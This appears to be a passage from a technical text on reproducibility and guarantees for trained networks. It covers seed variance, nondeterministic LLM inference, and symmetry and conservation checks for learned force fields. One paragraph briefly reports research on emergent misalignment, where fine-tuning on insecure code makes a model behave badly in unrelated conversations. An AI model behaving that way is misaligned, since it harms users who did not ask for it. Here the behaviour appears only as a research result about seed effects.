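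Their simplest example has no neural network. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this rate. If it is 0.1 per day, β could be 0.3 with D = 5, or 0.15 with D = 20. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but at the peak of the epidemic 6% of people are infectious with the first pair and 30% with the second. The values training returned depended on the starting guess for D.

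They then trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

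The spread in accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. Networks with similar accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. Two of these networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary photos on average, and for 51% of ObjectNet photos.

The language experiments used 100 versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, made by pretraining with five random seeds and fine-tuning each resulting model with 20 seeds. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90 for every version. D'Amour and colleagues then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to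 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

Calibration can also depend on the seed. Two networks trained with different seeds to detect eye disease had nearly identical calibration curves for the four camera types in their training data, but markedly different ones for a fifth type. An inference network that passes a calibration test on simulated data could have the same problem with real data.

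D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the seed partly determines how a network behaves in use, because the networks fail in different ways. If the mismatch between training and use were the only cause of such failures, all the networks would fail in the same way.

### How much of the spread is real

A difference in test accuracy between two seeds may also be luck. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) trained small image classifiers 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos. The networks trained longest averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best and worst seeds among them differed by 1.4 percentage points.

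Jordan split the test set in half to see whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. So picking the best of many seeds would have gained almost nothing on new photos.

The reason is that the networks' errors on different images were almost independent across trainings. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photo correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events are independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. This gives a way to estimate the real spread in accuracy:

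real variance ≈ variance across seeds − variance expected from independent errors

The standard deviation across seeds was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.034 points, or 0.033 by Jordan's more exact figure. Only about 5% of the variance in test scores came from real differences between the networks, and the rest came from the limited size of the test set.

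This does not refute the earlier study. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 photos, so independent errors could produce a spread of at most about 0.2 points on the pixelated versions, far below the observed 2.4. Jordan also found more real variation when the test images differed from the training images. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photos and 0.257 on sketches. Fine-tuning a large version of BERT was unstable even when the test data resembled the training data, with a real standard deviation of 2.08 points.

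The networks are not interchangeable even if they are equally accurate. For the photo that 36.2% of them classified correctly, the seed determines whether the answer is right. If a component of a world model fails on one kind of road, the proof must specify which kind.

### Newer and larger networks

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five training runs of each of five language models, using the average KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions. Early in training, the runs of each model became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They diverged when they began to use context, though their predictions kept improving. Runs of the larger models later converged again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as before training. On rare words, the runs ended further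 apart than they began. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so the study doesn't show how far today's models would converge.

Some larger models do vary with the seed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the training data came in the same order each time. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model had a larger effect than any change the study made to the data or training recipe. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, though with only three seeds its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length. So one training recipe can produce some properties consistently while others vary with the seed.

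The choice of seed made less difference in some other experiments. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) ran thousands of grammar experiments, training models with three seeds in each, and the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model varied by 0.5 points over three seeds. But the effect of an extra training stage on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who used a single seed could have concluded either that the stage helps or that it hurts.

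The same problem affects safety research. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both of the seeds tested, and three with only one. These counts somewhat overstate the role of the seed, because in each of those three models the effect had the same direction under both seeds, and in one of them it narrowly missed significance under the weaker seed (p = 0.051).

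Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order reduces the variation between training runs only slightly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Training also amplifies small differences. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between trained networks as changing the whole seed, although the result depended on the length of training. A rounding difference during training could have the same effect, so the seed alone does not determine the network.

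### Different outputs from the same weights

Rounding also matters after training. At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer, but commercial services often give different ones. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explained why the answers differ.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

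A server can give different results for the same input because it processes requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. For speed, the software splits long sums in different ways for different batch sizes. People often attribute the variation instead to the graphics processor, whose many cores may finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab point out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

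In the lab's experiment, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It gave 80 different answers, the most common one 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Suppose a proof represents this service as a deterministic map. At the 103rd token, the best such map has a total variation distance of 0.008 from the observed answers. For the whole answer, the distance is at least 0.922, because no single answer makes up more than 7.8% of those observed. Many events, such as whether the answer names the right city, may still have almost the same probability under the map as in the observed answers.

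The program is a deterministic function of the request and the rest of the batch. Its apparent randomness comes from traffic, which may differ between noon and midnight. Requests made close together may share the same conditions, so their errors can be correlated over time, like those of the taxiing aircraft's camera. It would therefore also be wrong to treat the service as a stochastic map with independent noise for every call.

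### How large the numerical differences get

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these setups, and the lengths of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In one example, the probabilities of the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the model chose a different word and the rest of its answer could differ.

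With 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy on that competition no longer varied, and accuracy on the other tests varied only slightly. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits to save memory and doing all calculations in 32 bits.

A component that makes a single yes-or-no decision is much less sensitive to numerical noise. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) varied the "execution contract", their term for the arithmetic that evaluates a model, including the rounding and the order of the sums. They had a 4-billion-parameter language model make 204,204 decisions on public records about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Strict 32-bit arithmetic on three processors gave the same decisions as 64-bit arithmetic. TF32, a faster format with more rounding, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, with only about 22 changed on both.

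A decision can change only if its score s is close enough to the threshold t:

|s − t| ≤ |δ|

If a car brakes when its score is at least 0.5, and the numerical error δ in the score is never more than 0.001, the error can change the decision only when the score is between 0.499 and 0.501. A proof can allow both decisions in that range, so it doesn't need probabilities for the rounding errors.

Larger changes to the number format need their own checks. An 8-bit version of a 24-billion-parameter model selected 54% of people in an employment task, compared with 45% for the 32-bit version. The 8-bit version also rounds the weights and uses different software, so Zhang and Chu do not attribute the difference to arithmetic alone.

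### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab's fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels (programs for graphics processors), all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a lower average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a popular program for running language models. Two reinforcement-learning runs also produced identical curves with further settings to control the training software.

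A single request that needs a reproducible answer can slow down all the others in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed reproducibility. Their alternative generates all tokens the fast way, then recalculates only those for requests that need reproducibility, in fixed-size groups, and discards any that do not match. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep most of the ordinary kernels and fix the shape of the batch instead.

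Some services give varying results even with a "deterministic" setting. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. Most of them gave identical token scores every time for a Llama model. For a Gemma model, all four configurations gave different scores in some cases when the batch changed, the software split the prompt differently, or it reused earlier calculations. These differences can change the chosen token, but do not always do so.

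Their own system, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also has a computer-checked proof that the same prompt and sampling state always lead to the same scores. The proof assumes that the compiler and processor work correctly, and it covers only one fixed configuration. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method for getting identical results on different types of processor. None of this makes the answers correct, since a program that always returns zeros is also deterministic, as Qin and colleagues note.

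### Three meanings for one phrase

A formal model has to state which of the following objects it contains.

| Meaning of "the trained network" | Mathematical object | What a guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen program | A single map, with fixed weights and fixed arithmetic | That program |
| A random result of training | A stochastic map from training data to networks | A share of all trainings |
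| Any acceptable network | A set of maps that meet a stated condition | Every network in the set |

A trained network is easiest to reason about as a frozen program. If that program is an image generator or another sampler, it is a stochastic map because it draws new noise on each run. If a verification tool treats the arithmetic as exact, the proof needs a margin for rounding error.

When studying a training method, it is natural to treat training as a stochastic map. Jordan describes a trained network as a draw from a distribution, as do Fehlauer and colleagues. But the share of training runs that produce a failing network is hard to measure. If ten trained networks all pass a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is 26%. With 50 networks, the limit is about 6%.

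A set gives the strongest guarantee, provided that it is not too large. If we accept every road model with an average error of at most 1%, the set includes the earlier model that is completely wrong on frosty nights, so no useful guarantee about those nights can hold for the whole set. The condition for membership has to limit the behaviour that the proof relies on. In the taxiing example, the proof covers any controller that stays within the range of steering angles for each cell, whatever its weights.

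### Drawing a network once or for every call

Suppose training produces one of ten networks with equal probability, and each fails on a different tenth of the inputs. On any input, exactly one of the ten networks fails, so the probability of failure is 0.1. A system calls the network twice on the same input, and an accident happens if both calls fail.

If the system draws a new network for each call, the probability of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If it draws one network and uses it for both calls, the probability is 0.1, because the second call repeats the first.

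Write T(w | D) for the probability that training on data D produces weights w, and f(y | w, x) for the probability that those weights give output y for input x. The joint probability of two outputs is then:

drawn once: Σ_w T(w | D) f(y₁ | w, x₁) f(y₂ | w, x₂)

redrawn: [Σ_w T(w | D) f(y₁ | w, x₁)] × [Σ_w T(w | D) f(y₂ | w, x₂)]

In a string diagram, a system that draws its network once has a single training box, and the network's wire forks after it. A system that redraws the network copies the training data first and sends the copies to two training boxes. The two diagrams are equal only if training commutes with copying, which means that training is deterministic. Training becomes deterministic when the seed and anything else that varies are explicit inputs to the training box. The seed's wire can then fork to give the same network twice.

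The mistake is easy to make because averaging over w gives a stochastic map from inputs to outputs that is correct for any single call. Using that map twice draws w independently for each call, as if the network were retrained in between, whereas deployed systems keep the same w across calls.

Tests on random inputs would not reveal the mistake, because two calls on independent, uniformly random inputs both fail with probability 0.01 in either system. In Jordan's data, too, the two photos mentioned earlier are classified almost as if by separate networks. But 63.8% of the networks misclassify the harder photo, so two calls on it both fail with probability 0.638 if the network stays the same and 0.407 if it is redrawn between calls.

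Redrawing the network for each call can also be the pessimistic assumption. If one failure is enough to cause an accident, the probability of an accident in the ten-network example is 0.1 with a single network and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 with a new network for each of the two calls.

An engineer could install two separately trained networks as mutual backups, as the redrawn diagram describes. The figure of 0.01 would still usually be too low for the probability that both are wrong, because networks trained on the same data tend to make errors on the same inputs. Jordan cites earlier work showing that two such networks disagree about as often as each one is wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when only one is wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 10%, then each is wrong alone on 5% and both are wrong together on another 5%, so the backup prevents only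 half of the failures.

### What survives retraining

| Source of the guarantee | After retraining |
|---|---|
| The design ensures the property for all weights | Still holds |
| A trusted program checks or corrects each result | Still holds, but may take longer or reject more |
| A proof uses only stated limits on the outputs | Holds if the new network meets the limits |
| A proof uses the exact weights | Needs a new proof |
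| A test measured average error on data from the training source | Often close, but needs a new test to be certain |
| A test measured behaviour on rare or unfamiliar inputs | Needs a new test |

Guide types hold for all weights, so retraining does not invalidate them. Importance sampling also converges after retraining, provided that the new guide still covers the posterior.

When a network is retrained, its average accuracy often stays about the same, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but its confusion matrix for dark runways might change if most of the training images were bright. A distance test of a sampler on one input provides little information about the retrained sampler.

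A new processor or number format can also invalidate a result, because it changes the arithmetic of the frozen program. A proof that allows for the largest possible rounding error in a decision still holds after such a change. Such a proof is harder to construct for long answers, because one changed token alters the input to every later step.

Retraining one part of a world model can also break a guarantee about another. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that in industry, changed predictions from a new model can disrupt systems built around the old one. In the road model, retraining the weather component can change the prior probability of ice. The network that infers the state of the road would then be wrong even though its weights had not changed.

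## Learned force fields checked against symmetry and energy conservation

Retraining a network can undo most guarantees about it, but not those that its design ensures for all weights. Such designs are common in chemistry, where networks predict the forces between atoms. Correct forces obey a few exact laws, so researchers can find errors in a network's predictions without knowing the correct forces.

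A molecular simulation moves atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) and needs the force on every atom at each step. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. Such a network is called a learned force field, or machine-learned interatomic potential. It is one part of a world model, and the other part is Newton's laws of motion, which are written by hand.

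Simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps, far too many for the error bounds for long chains to be useful. Conservation of energy still limits the atoms' kinetic energy. If the forces come from a potential energy that is never below V_min, and the atoms start with a total energy of E, their kinetic energy can never exceed E − V_min, however long the simulation runs, apart from errors due to the finite steps.

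### Laws that need no reference calculation

Let r be the positions of all the atoms, V(r) their potential energy and F(r) the forces on them. For any rotation Q:

V(Qr) = V(r) and F(Qr) = Q F(r)

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, so the energy is invariant. The forces rotate with the molecule, so they are equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. To check this, one computes the forces on a molecule, rotates the molecule, computes the forces again, and compares them with the original forces rotated the same way. Any mismatch is an error in the network's output.

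An ordinary accuracy test needs a quantum calculation for every test structure. Its result depends on the approximations in that calculation, and it can be misleading if the structure was in the network's training data.

Energy conservation is another exact law. The forces are the downhill slopes of a single energy, F = −∇V, so moving the atoms around any closed loop takes no net work. A conservative network outputs the energy, which software differentiates to get the forces, while a direct-force network outputs the forces directly. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, estimate that differentiation typically makes a network two to three times slower to run and three times slower to train. Some force fields, such as ORB and EquiformerV2, therefore predict forces directly and rely on training to make them nearly conservative.

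### Measuring non-conservation

The force Jacobian J is a table that gives the change in each force component when each coordinate changes:

J_ij = ∂F_i / ∂r_j

If the forces come from an energy, J_ij is minus a second derivative of that energy. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so J_ij = J_ji. Bigi and colleagues measure non-conservation by the antisymmetric share of the Jacobian:

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

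Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. λ is 0 for a conservative force and 1 for a force with no conservative component.

The planar force F = (−x − 0.1y, −y + 0.1x) pulls a particle towards the origin and also pushes it slightly anticlockwise. Its Jacobian has the rows (−1, −0.1) and (0.1, −1), and the antisymmetric part has the rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0). So λ = √0.02 / √2.02, or about 0.10.

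The anticlockwise push is 0.1 at every point on a circle of radius 1. The circle is 2π long, so one lap gives the particle 0.2π, or about 0.63, units of energy. Without the sideways push, pulling the particle from the centre out to the circle would take only 0.5 units. A particle of mass 1 that starts in an anticlockwise orbit spirals outwards, and after ten laps it is about 23 times as far from the centre.

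This force passes the rotation check perfectly, because turning the plane turns the force with it. It fails a mirror check, because reflection would make its counterclockwise sideways push clockwise.

For liquid water, Bigi and colleagues measured a λ of 0.015 for ORB, 0.017 for EquiformerV2, and only 0.004 for PET-NC, a direct-force version of the PET network that they trained on water. Although these averages are small, the antisymmetric part was comparable in size to the Jacobian itself for atoms about 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is 10^−10 metres). Slow movements that involve many distant atoms are therefore affected most, in relative terms.

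They also rotated and deformed one water molecule in the liquid and returned it to its starting position. The net work was 132 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) for PET-NC, 15 for ORB and −241 for EquiformerV2, compared with a typical thermal energy of about 26 meV at room temperature. The net work around one loop is a poor guide to how fast a simulation heats up, though, since ORB's was smaller than PET-NC's but its simulation heated up much faster.

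### What direct forces do in a simulation

On test data, PET-NC, the direct version, had a moderately higher average force error than PET, the conservative version (about 25 meV per ångström versus 19). But in a simulation of isolated water, PET kept a stable temperature, while PET-NC heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond and ORB heated it ten times faster. At PET-NC's rate, water at room temperature would reach its boiling point in about ten picoseconds.

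Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady. A local thermostat acts on each atom separately, and a global one rescales all the speeds together. The table gives the average temperature error in degrees for a target of 300 kelvin.

| Model and thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET-NC, weak local | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
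| PET-NC, strong local | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PET-NC, strong global | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB, weak local | +51.0 | +60.4 | +33 |
| ORB, strong local | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| ORB, strong global | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |

The strong local thermostat gives the right temperatures, but it slows the molecules' movement through the liquid by a factor of about five. A simulation then needs more steps to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. The global thermostat largely preserves this movement and gives the right average temperature, but in the ORB simulation the hydrogen atoms were over 100 degrees hotter than the oxygen atoms, whereas in a real liquid at equilibrium both have the same temperature.

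Direct forces also caused problems in geometry optimization, which moves atoms along the forces until the forces vanish. If the forces do net work around a loop, the atoms may circle forever. Bigi and colleagues counted how often each model reached a stable structure within 1,000 steps.

| Model | Forces | Single water molecules | Liquid water | Small organic molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Conservative | 94% | 83% | 94% |
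| SevenNet | Conservative | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| ORB | Direct | 69% | 9% | 1% |
| PET | Conservative | 83% | 58% | Not tested |
| PET-NC | Direct | 75% | 52% | Not tested |

ORB differs from MACE and SevenNet in more than its forces, so the forces alone may not explain why it failed so badly. PET and PET-NC have almost the same design and training data, and the gap between them is only six to eight points. The convergence criterion was also strict, which helps to explain why even PET failed on 42% of the liquid samples. Less precise matrix multiplication, which is ORB's default, also reduced its success rate on a set of materials from 76% to 10%.

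### Using both kinds of force

Bigi and colleagues recommend a network that predicts both an energy and direct forces. The simulation uses the fast direct forces at every step. At every eighth step, it also differentiates the energy to get the conservative forces, and adds eight times the difference between these and the direct forces. Over each cycle, the atoms then receive roughly the push that the conservative forces would have given them.

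With this method and the strong global thermostat, the average temperatures of hydrogen and oxygen were both within 0.1 degrees of the target. The simulation was about 20% slower than one with direct forces alone, whereas using conservative forces at every step would roughly double the running time. Training can also start with direct forces and then fine-tune the energy, which takes much less time than training a conservative network from scratch.

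Gouraud, Cattin and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping*, use a smaller network for the fast part of the calculation. They trained a direct-force network with 287,000 parameters to imitate a conservative one with 9.5 million. During simulation, the large network periodically corrects the small one. The small network's forces always add up to zero and rotate with the molecule, whatever its weights. The method was 15% to 30% faster than an earlier version whose small network was conservative. Applied to another force field, MACE-OFF23, it ran 3.7 to 5.6 times as fast as using the large network at every step. The corrections cannot be too far apart, because they can then resonate with the molecules' vibrations and make the simulation unstable.

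### Checking 64 potentials

In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) turned exact laws into 14 automatic checks and applied them to 64 pretrained force fields. The checks fall into four families.

| Family | Examples of the laws |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and invariance | Forces rotate with the structure; describing the same crystal by a different repeating cell changes nothing |
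| Self-consistency | Forces match the slope of the energy; the force Jacobian is symmetric |
| Statistical equilibrium | The temperature implied by the forces equals the temperature implied by the speeds |
| Regularity | Stretching a bond changes the energy smoothly, with a single minimum |

The checks need only a force field's outputs, so they work for any design. They use small structures, each made of a single element, and every force field was tested on the same structures for ten elements. A full run took a median of 24 minutes on one workstation.

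Each check measures a deviation d from the exact value and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(−d / c)

Each check has a fixed tolerance c, and a deviation equal to c gives a score of 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean of the separate scores, so one bad failure lowers it sharply. No score can fall below 10^−12, so a force field with 13 perfect scores and one at this minimum gets 0.14 overall.

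As a control, Hänseroth and Dreßler tested the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula from the 1920s in which atoms attract at a distance and repel when close. It obeys all the laws exactly and scored 0.99, losing points mainly on the equilibrium checks because short simulations give noisy averages. Most of the learned force fields scored about as well as the control on those checks, so the checks can only expose gross failures.

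They also added deliberate defects to the formula. In one test, two altered versions had identical forces. One had its energy changed to match those forces, while the other kept the original, exact energy. An ordinary test would favour the version with the exact energy, but that version scored 0.43 on the conservation check because its forces did not match its energy. The consistent version scored 1.00. In another test, they added a sideways push like the one in the planar example. This did not affect the energy, but the score for Jacobian symmetry fell to 0.41.

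### What the scores measure

The reported errors of all 64 force fields are close to the accuracy of quantum calculations, but their overall scores ranged from 0.95 for a version of MACE to 0.01 for ORB-v2. The networks that predict forces directly failed several self-consistency checks together, as expected if their forces are not derived from an energy.

ORB-v3 comes in direct and conservative versions with the same underlying network, which allows a cleaner comparison. The conservative version scored 0.82 for matching the slope of the energy, and the direct version scored 0.21. If the mismatch were the same for every element, these scores would correspond to mismatches of about 0.01 and 0.08 eV per ångström. For Jacobian symmetry, the conservative version scored 0.42 and the direct version 0.13.

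A force computed by differentiating an energy should score 1 on both checks. The shortfall may be due to 32-bit arithmetic, which forces the checks to compare points that are farther apart. But this cannot fully explain the shortfall on the slope check, where the same arithmetic would lower the Lennard-Jones score by only about 0.01. The 14 force fields that can use 64-bit arithmetic had a median score of 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the other 50. All 14 belong to the MACE and DPA families, so the data do not show how much of this gap is due to arithmetic rather than design. Hänseroth and Dreßler acknowledge this confound.

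The scores also depend on the tolerances. In the rotation check, a force mismatch of 0.01 eV per ångström, only about half of PET's ordinary test error on water, lowers the score to exp(−10), or about 0.00005. Two versions of PET scored 0.00 on this check and about 0.1 overall, although the ordinary average of the larger version's scores was 0.75. Bigi and colleagues cite evidence that broken rotation symmetry often has negligible or easily controlled effects on simulations, so a very low overall score does not by itself mean that a force field is unusable.

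At a resting position, moving or turning a whole cluster of atoms should meet no resistance, which means that the Jacobian should have exactly six zero modes. No learned force field matched the control on this check, and Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that the rigid motions meet resistance in all of them. This conclusion seems too strong, because the MACE-MP-0 models scored between 0.64 and 0.84 even though moving or turning the cluster doesn't change their energies. The likely reason is that the check also counts modes that are merely close to zero and lowers the score for any number other than six, so an unusually soft vibration can lower the score even if the model violates no physical law.

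A check can also miss a failure that another one catches. Running a simulation backwards from its end should bring the atoms back to where they started. Direct-force networks mostly pass this check because the standard method for updating positions is reversible for any force that depends only on position. The particle in the planar example would also retrace its spiral to its starting point.

### Better test error and a worse simulation

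Hänseroth and Dreßler then fine-tuned a small MACE model on 572 quantum calculations for molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. They did this in three ways: adjusting all the weights freely, training small additions to frozen weights (LoRA), and mixing some of the original training data with the new data (replay).

| Model | Force error on held-out data (eV per ångström) | Overall score | Simulation of a related sulfur crystal |
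|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Higher than all three below | 0.91 | Completed |
| All weights free | 0.055 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | Completed |
| Replay | 0.151 | 0.99 | Completed |

All three fine-tuned models also reproduced the energy barrier that a sulfur vacancy must cross to move, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning. The model with free weights was the best as measured by that barrier and the held-out error. But when it was used to simulate the sulfur crystal, the atoms heated from 300 to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and soon afterwards their coordinates were no longer valid numbers.

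This model still passed the checks for rotation, mirror symmetry and conservation, because MACE's design ensures those properties. Those checks were not enough, since the bound on kinetic energy depends on V_min. If fine-tuning creates a deep false minimum in the energy, V_min is very low, and atoms can fall into that minimum and speed up without breaking conservation. The model failed several other checks. For example, in a group of three atoms, the extra energy that depends on all three should vanish as one of them moves far away, but in this model it did not.

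The held-out data came from the same narrow source as the fine-tuning data, so testing on them could not detect damage elsewhere. The checks that take little compute did detect it, although this is a single failure among four models. The LoRA model had the lowest smoothness score of the four, 0.20, but its simulation still ran normally.

### A wrong potential can obey every law

A force field can score high and still be wrong, because the score only measures consistency. The forces (−x, −y) and (−2x, −2y) both rotate correctly and conserve energy, though the second is twice as strong. Newtonian gravity and a spring force would also both pass, even though the orbit experiment showed how important it is to distinguish such laws. Hänseroth and Dreßler stress the same point about the Lennard-Jones potential, which scored 0.99 but describes real materials poorly.

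Such errors can matter a great deal for a proof. The rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the rate by a factor of nearly 50, and all 14 checks could still pass. The checks also cover only small structures of one element, so they provide little evidence about compounds.

### Building the laws in

Forces computed by differentiating a learned energy are conservative whatever the network's weights, apart from rounding error. The main drawback is the extra computation, because training on forces requires differentiating twice, once to obtain the forces and again to adjust the weights. Elsharkawy, Mikuni and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMol*, adapted a particle-physics network to molecules and built conservation into only the smallest of their three models because of this extra computation.

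They also made that model equivariant by removing the atoms' raw coordinates from its inputs. Rotating a molecule does not change the distances between its atoms, so it does not change an energy computed from those distances. Removing the coordinates reduced performance significantly, and they made up for this by adding angles between neighbouring atoms, which rotation also leaves unchanged.

Another option is to leave the network as it is and average its outputs over a set of transformations g:

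f_sym(x) = average over g of g · f(g⁻¹ · x)

To compute each term, we undo a transformation on the input, run the network and apply the transformation to the output. In the planar example, we can average over the identity transformation and reflection in the x-axis. The original force is (−x − 0.1y, −y + 0.1x). Reflecting the position, computing the force and reflecting it back gives (−x + 0.1y, −y − 0.1x). The average is (−x, −y), which has no sideways push.

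Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend a similar average for crystals. Some networks that respect rotational symmetry but not mirror symmetry predict stresses that symmetry forbids, and these can slowly distort a simulated crystal. Averaging the predicted stresses for the crystal and its inverted image removes the forbidden stresses exactly, but takes twice the computation.

Averaging also made the planar force conservative, but only because the system was one particle in a plane. EquiformerV2's forces are rotation-equivariant, but they still did net work around the loop in water.

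### Symmetrising a stochastic network

Averaging suits forces, but it can ruin the output of a sampler. If a generator places a molecule either on the left or on the right, the average position is in the middle, where the molecule never is. Cornish uses Markov categories to derive a method that keeps the output random. The requirement is stochastic equivariance:

k(dy | g · x) = g · k(dy | x)

The distribution of outputs must transform with the input, but individual samples need not match. For an input x, the method has four steps:

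1. Draw a transformation G from a distribution γ that may depend on x.
2. Apply the inverse of G to x.
3. Run the network on the result and draw an output.
4. Apply G to the output and return it.

Suppose a network predicts which way a ball will fall from a symmetric ridge. It gives a ball slightly to the left a 0.9 probability of falling left, but gives a ball the same distance to the right only a 0.7 probability of falling right. These should be equal. We let G be either the identity or a reflection, with equal probability. For the ball on the right, half the runs use the network directly and give a 0.7 probability of falling right. The other half reflect the ball to the left, get a 0.9 probability of falling left, and reflect that outcome into a fall to the right. The average is 0.8, and the same calculation gives the ball on the left a 0.8 probability of falling left.

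If the true probability is 0.9 on both sides, the largest error has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. In general, if the real process has the symmetry, symmetrising a network cannot increase its worst-case total variation distance from that process, because each new output distribution is an average of distributions that each have the same error as the network's original output on a transformed input. But if the true probability were 0.5, both sides would still be wrong.

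The method works only if γ is equivariant, so that transforming the input by h changes the draw from G to hG. The network still receives the same input, because (hG)⁻¹ · (h · x) = G⁻¹ · x, but the last step applies hG instead of G, which transforms the output distribution by h. For rotations and reflections, choosing G uniformly at random always makes γ equivariant. There is no uniform distribution over all shifts in space, but the program can instead subtract the centre of a group of atoms from their positions, run the network and add the centre back.

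Cornish's theorem also covers networks that already have some of the wanted symmetries. Here G is the whole group of wanted symmetries, and H is the group the network already respects. The theorem assumes that a coset map exists, which treats two transformations in G as the same if they differ only by one in H. It then gives an exact correspondence between maps that respect H and maps that respect G but take a coset as an extra input. An equivariant γ supplies the coset. The coset map always exists for continuous stochastic maps between topological spaces, but Cornish does not prove this for all measurable ones. If the network starts with no symmetry, the assumption holds automatically.

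The procedure does not change a network that already has all the symmetries. Joining two equivariant maps gives another equivariant map, so a model built entirely from such maps keeps the symmetry.

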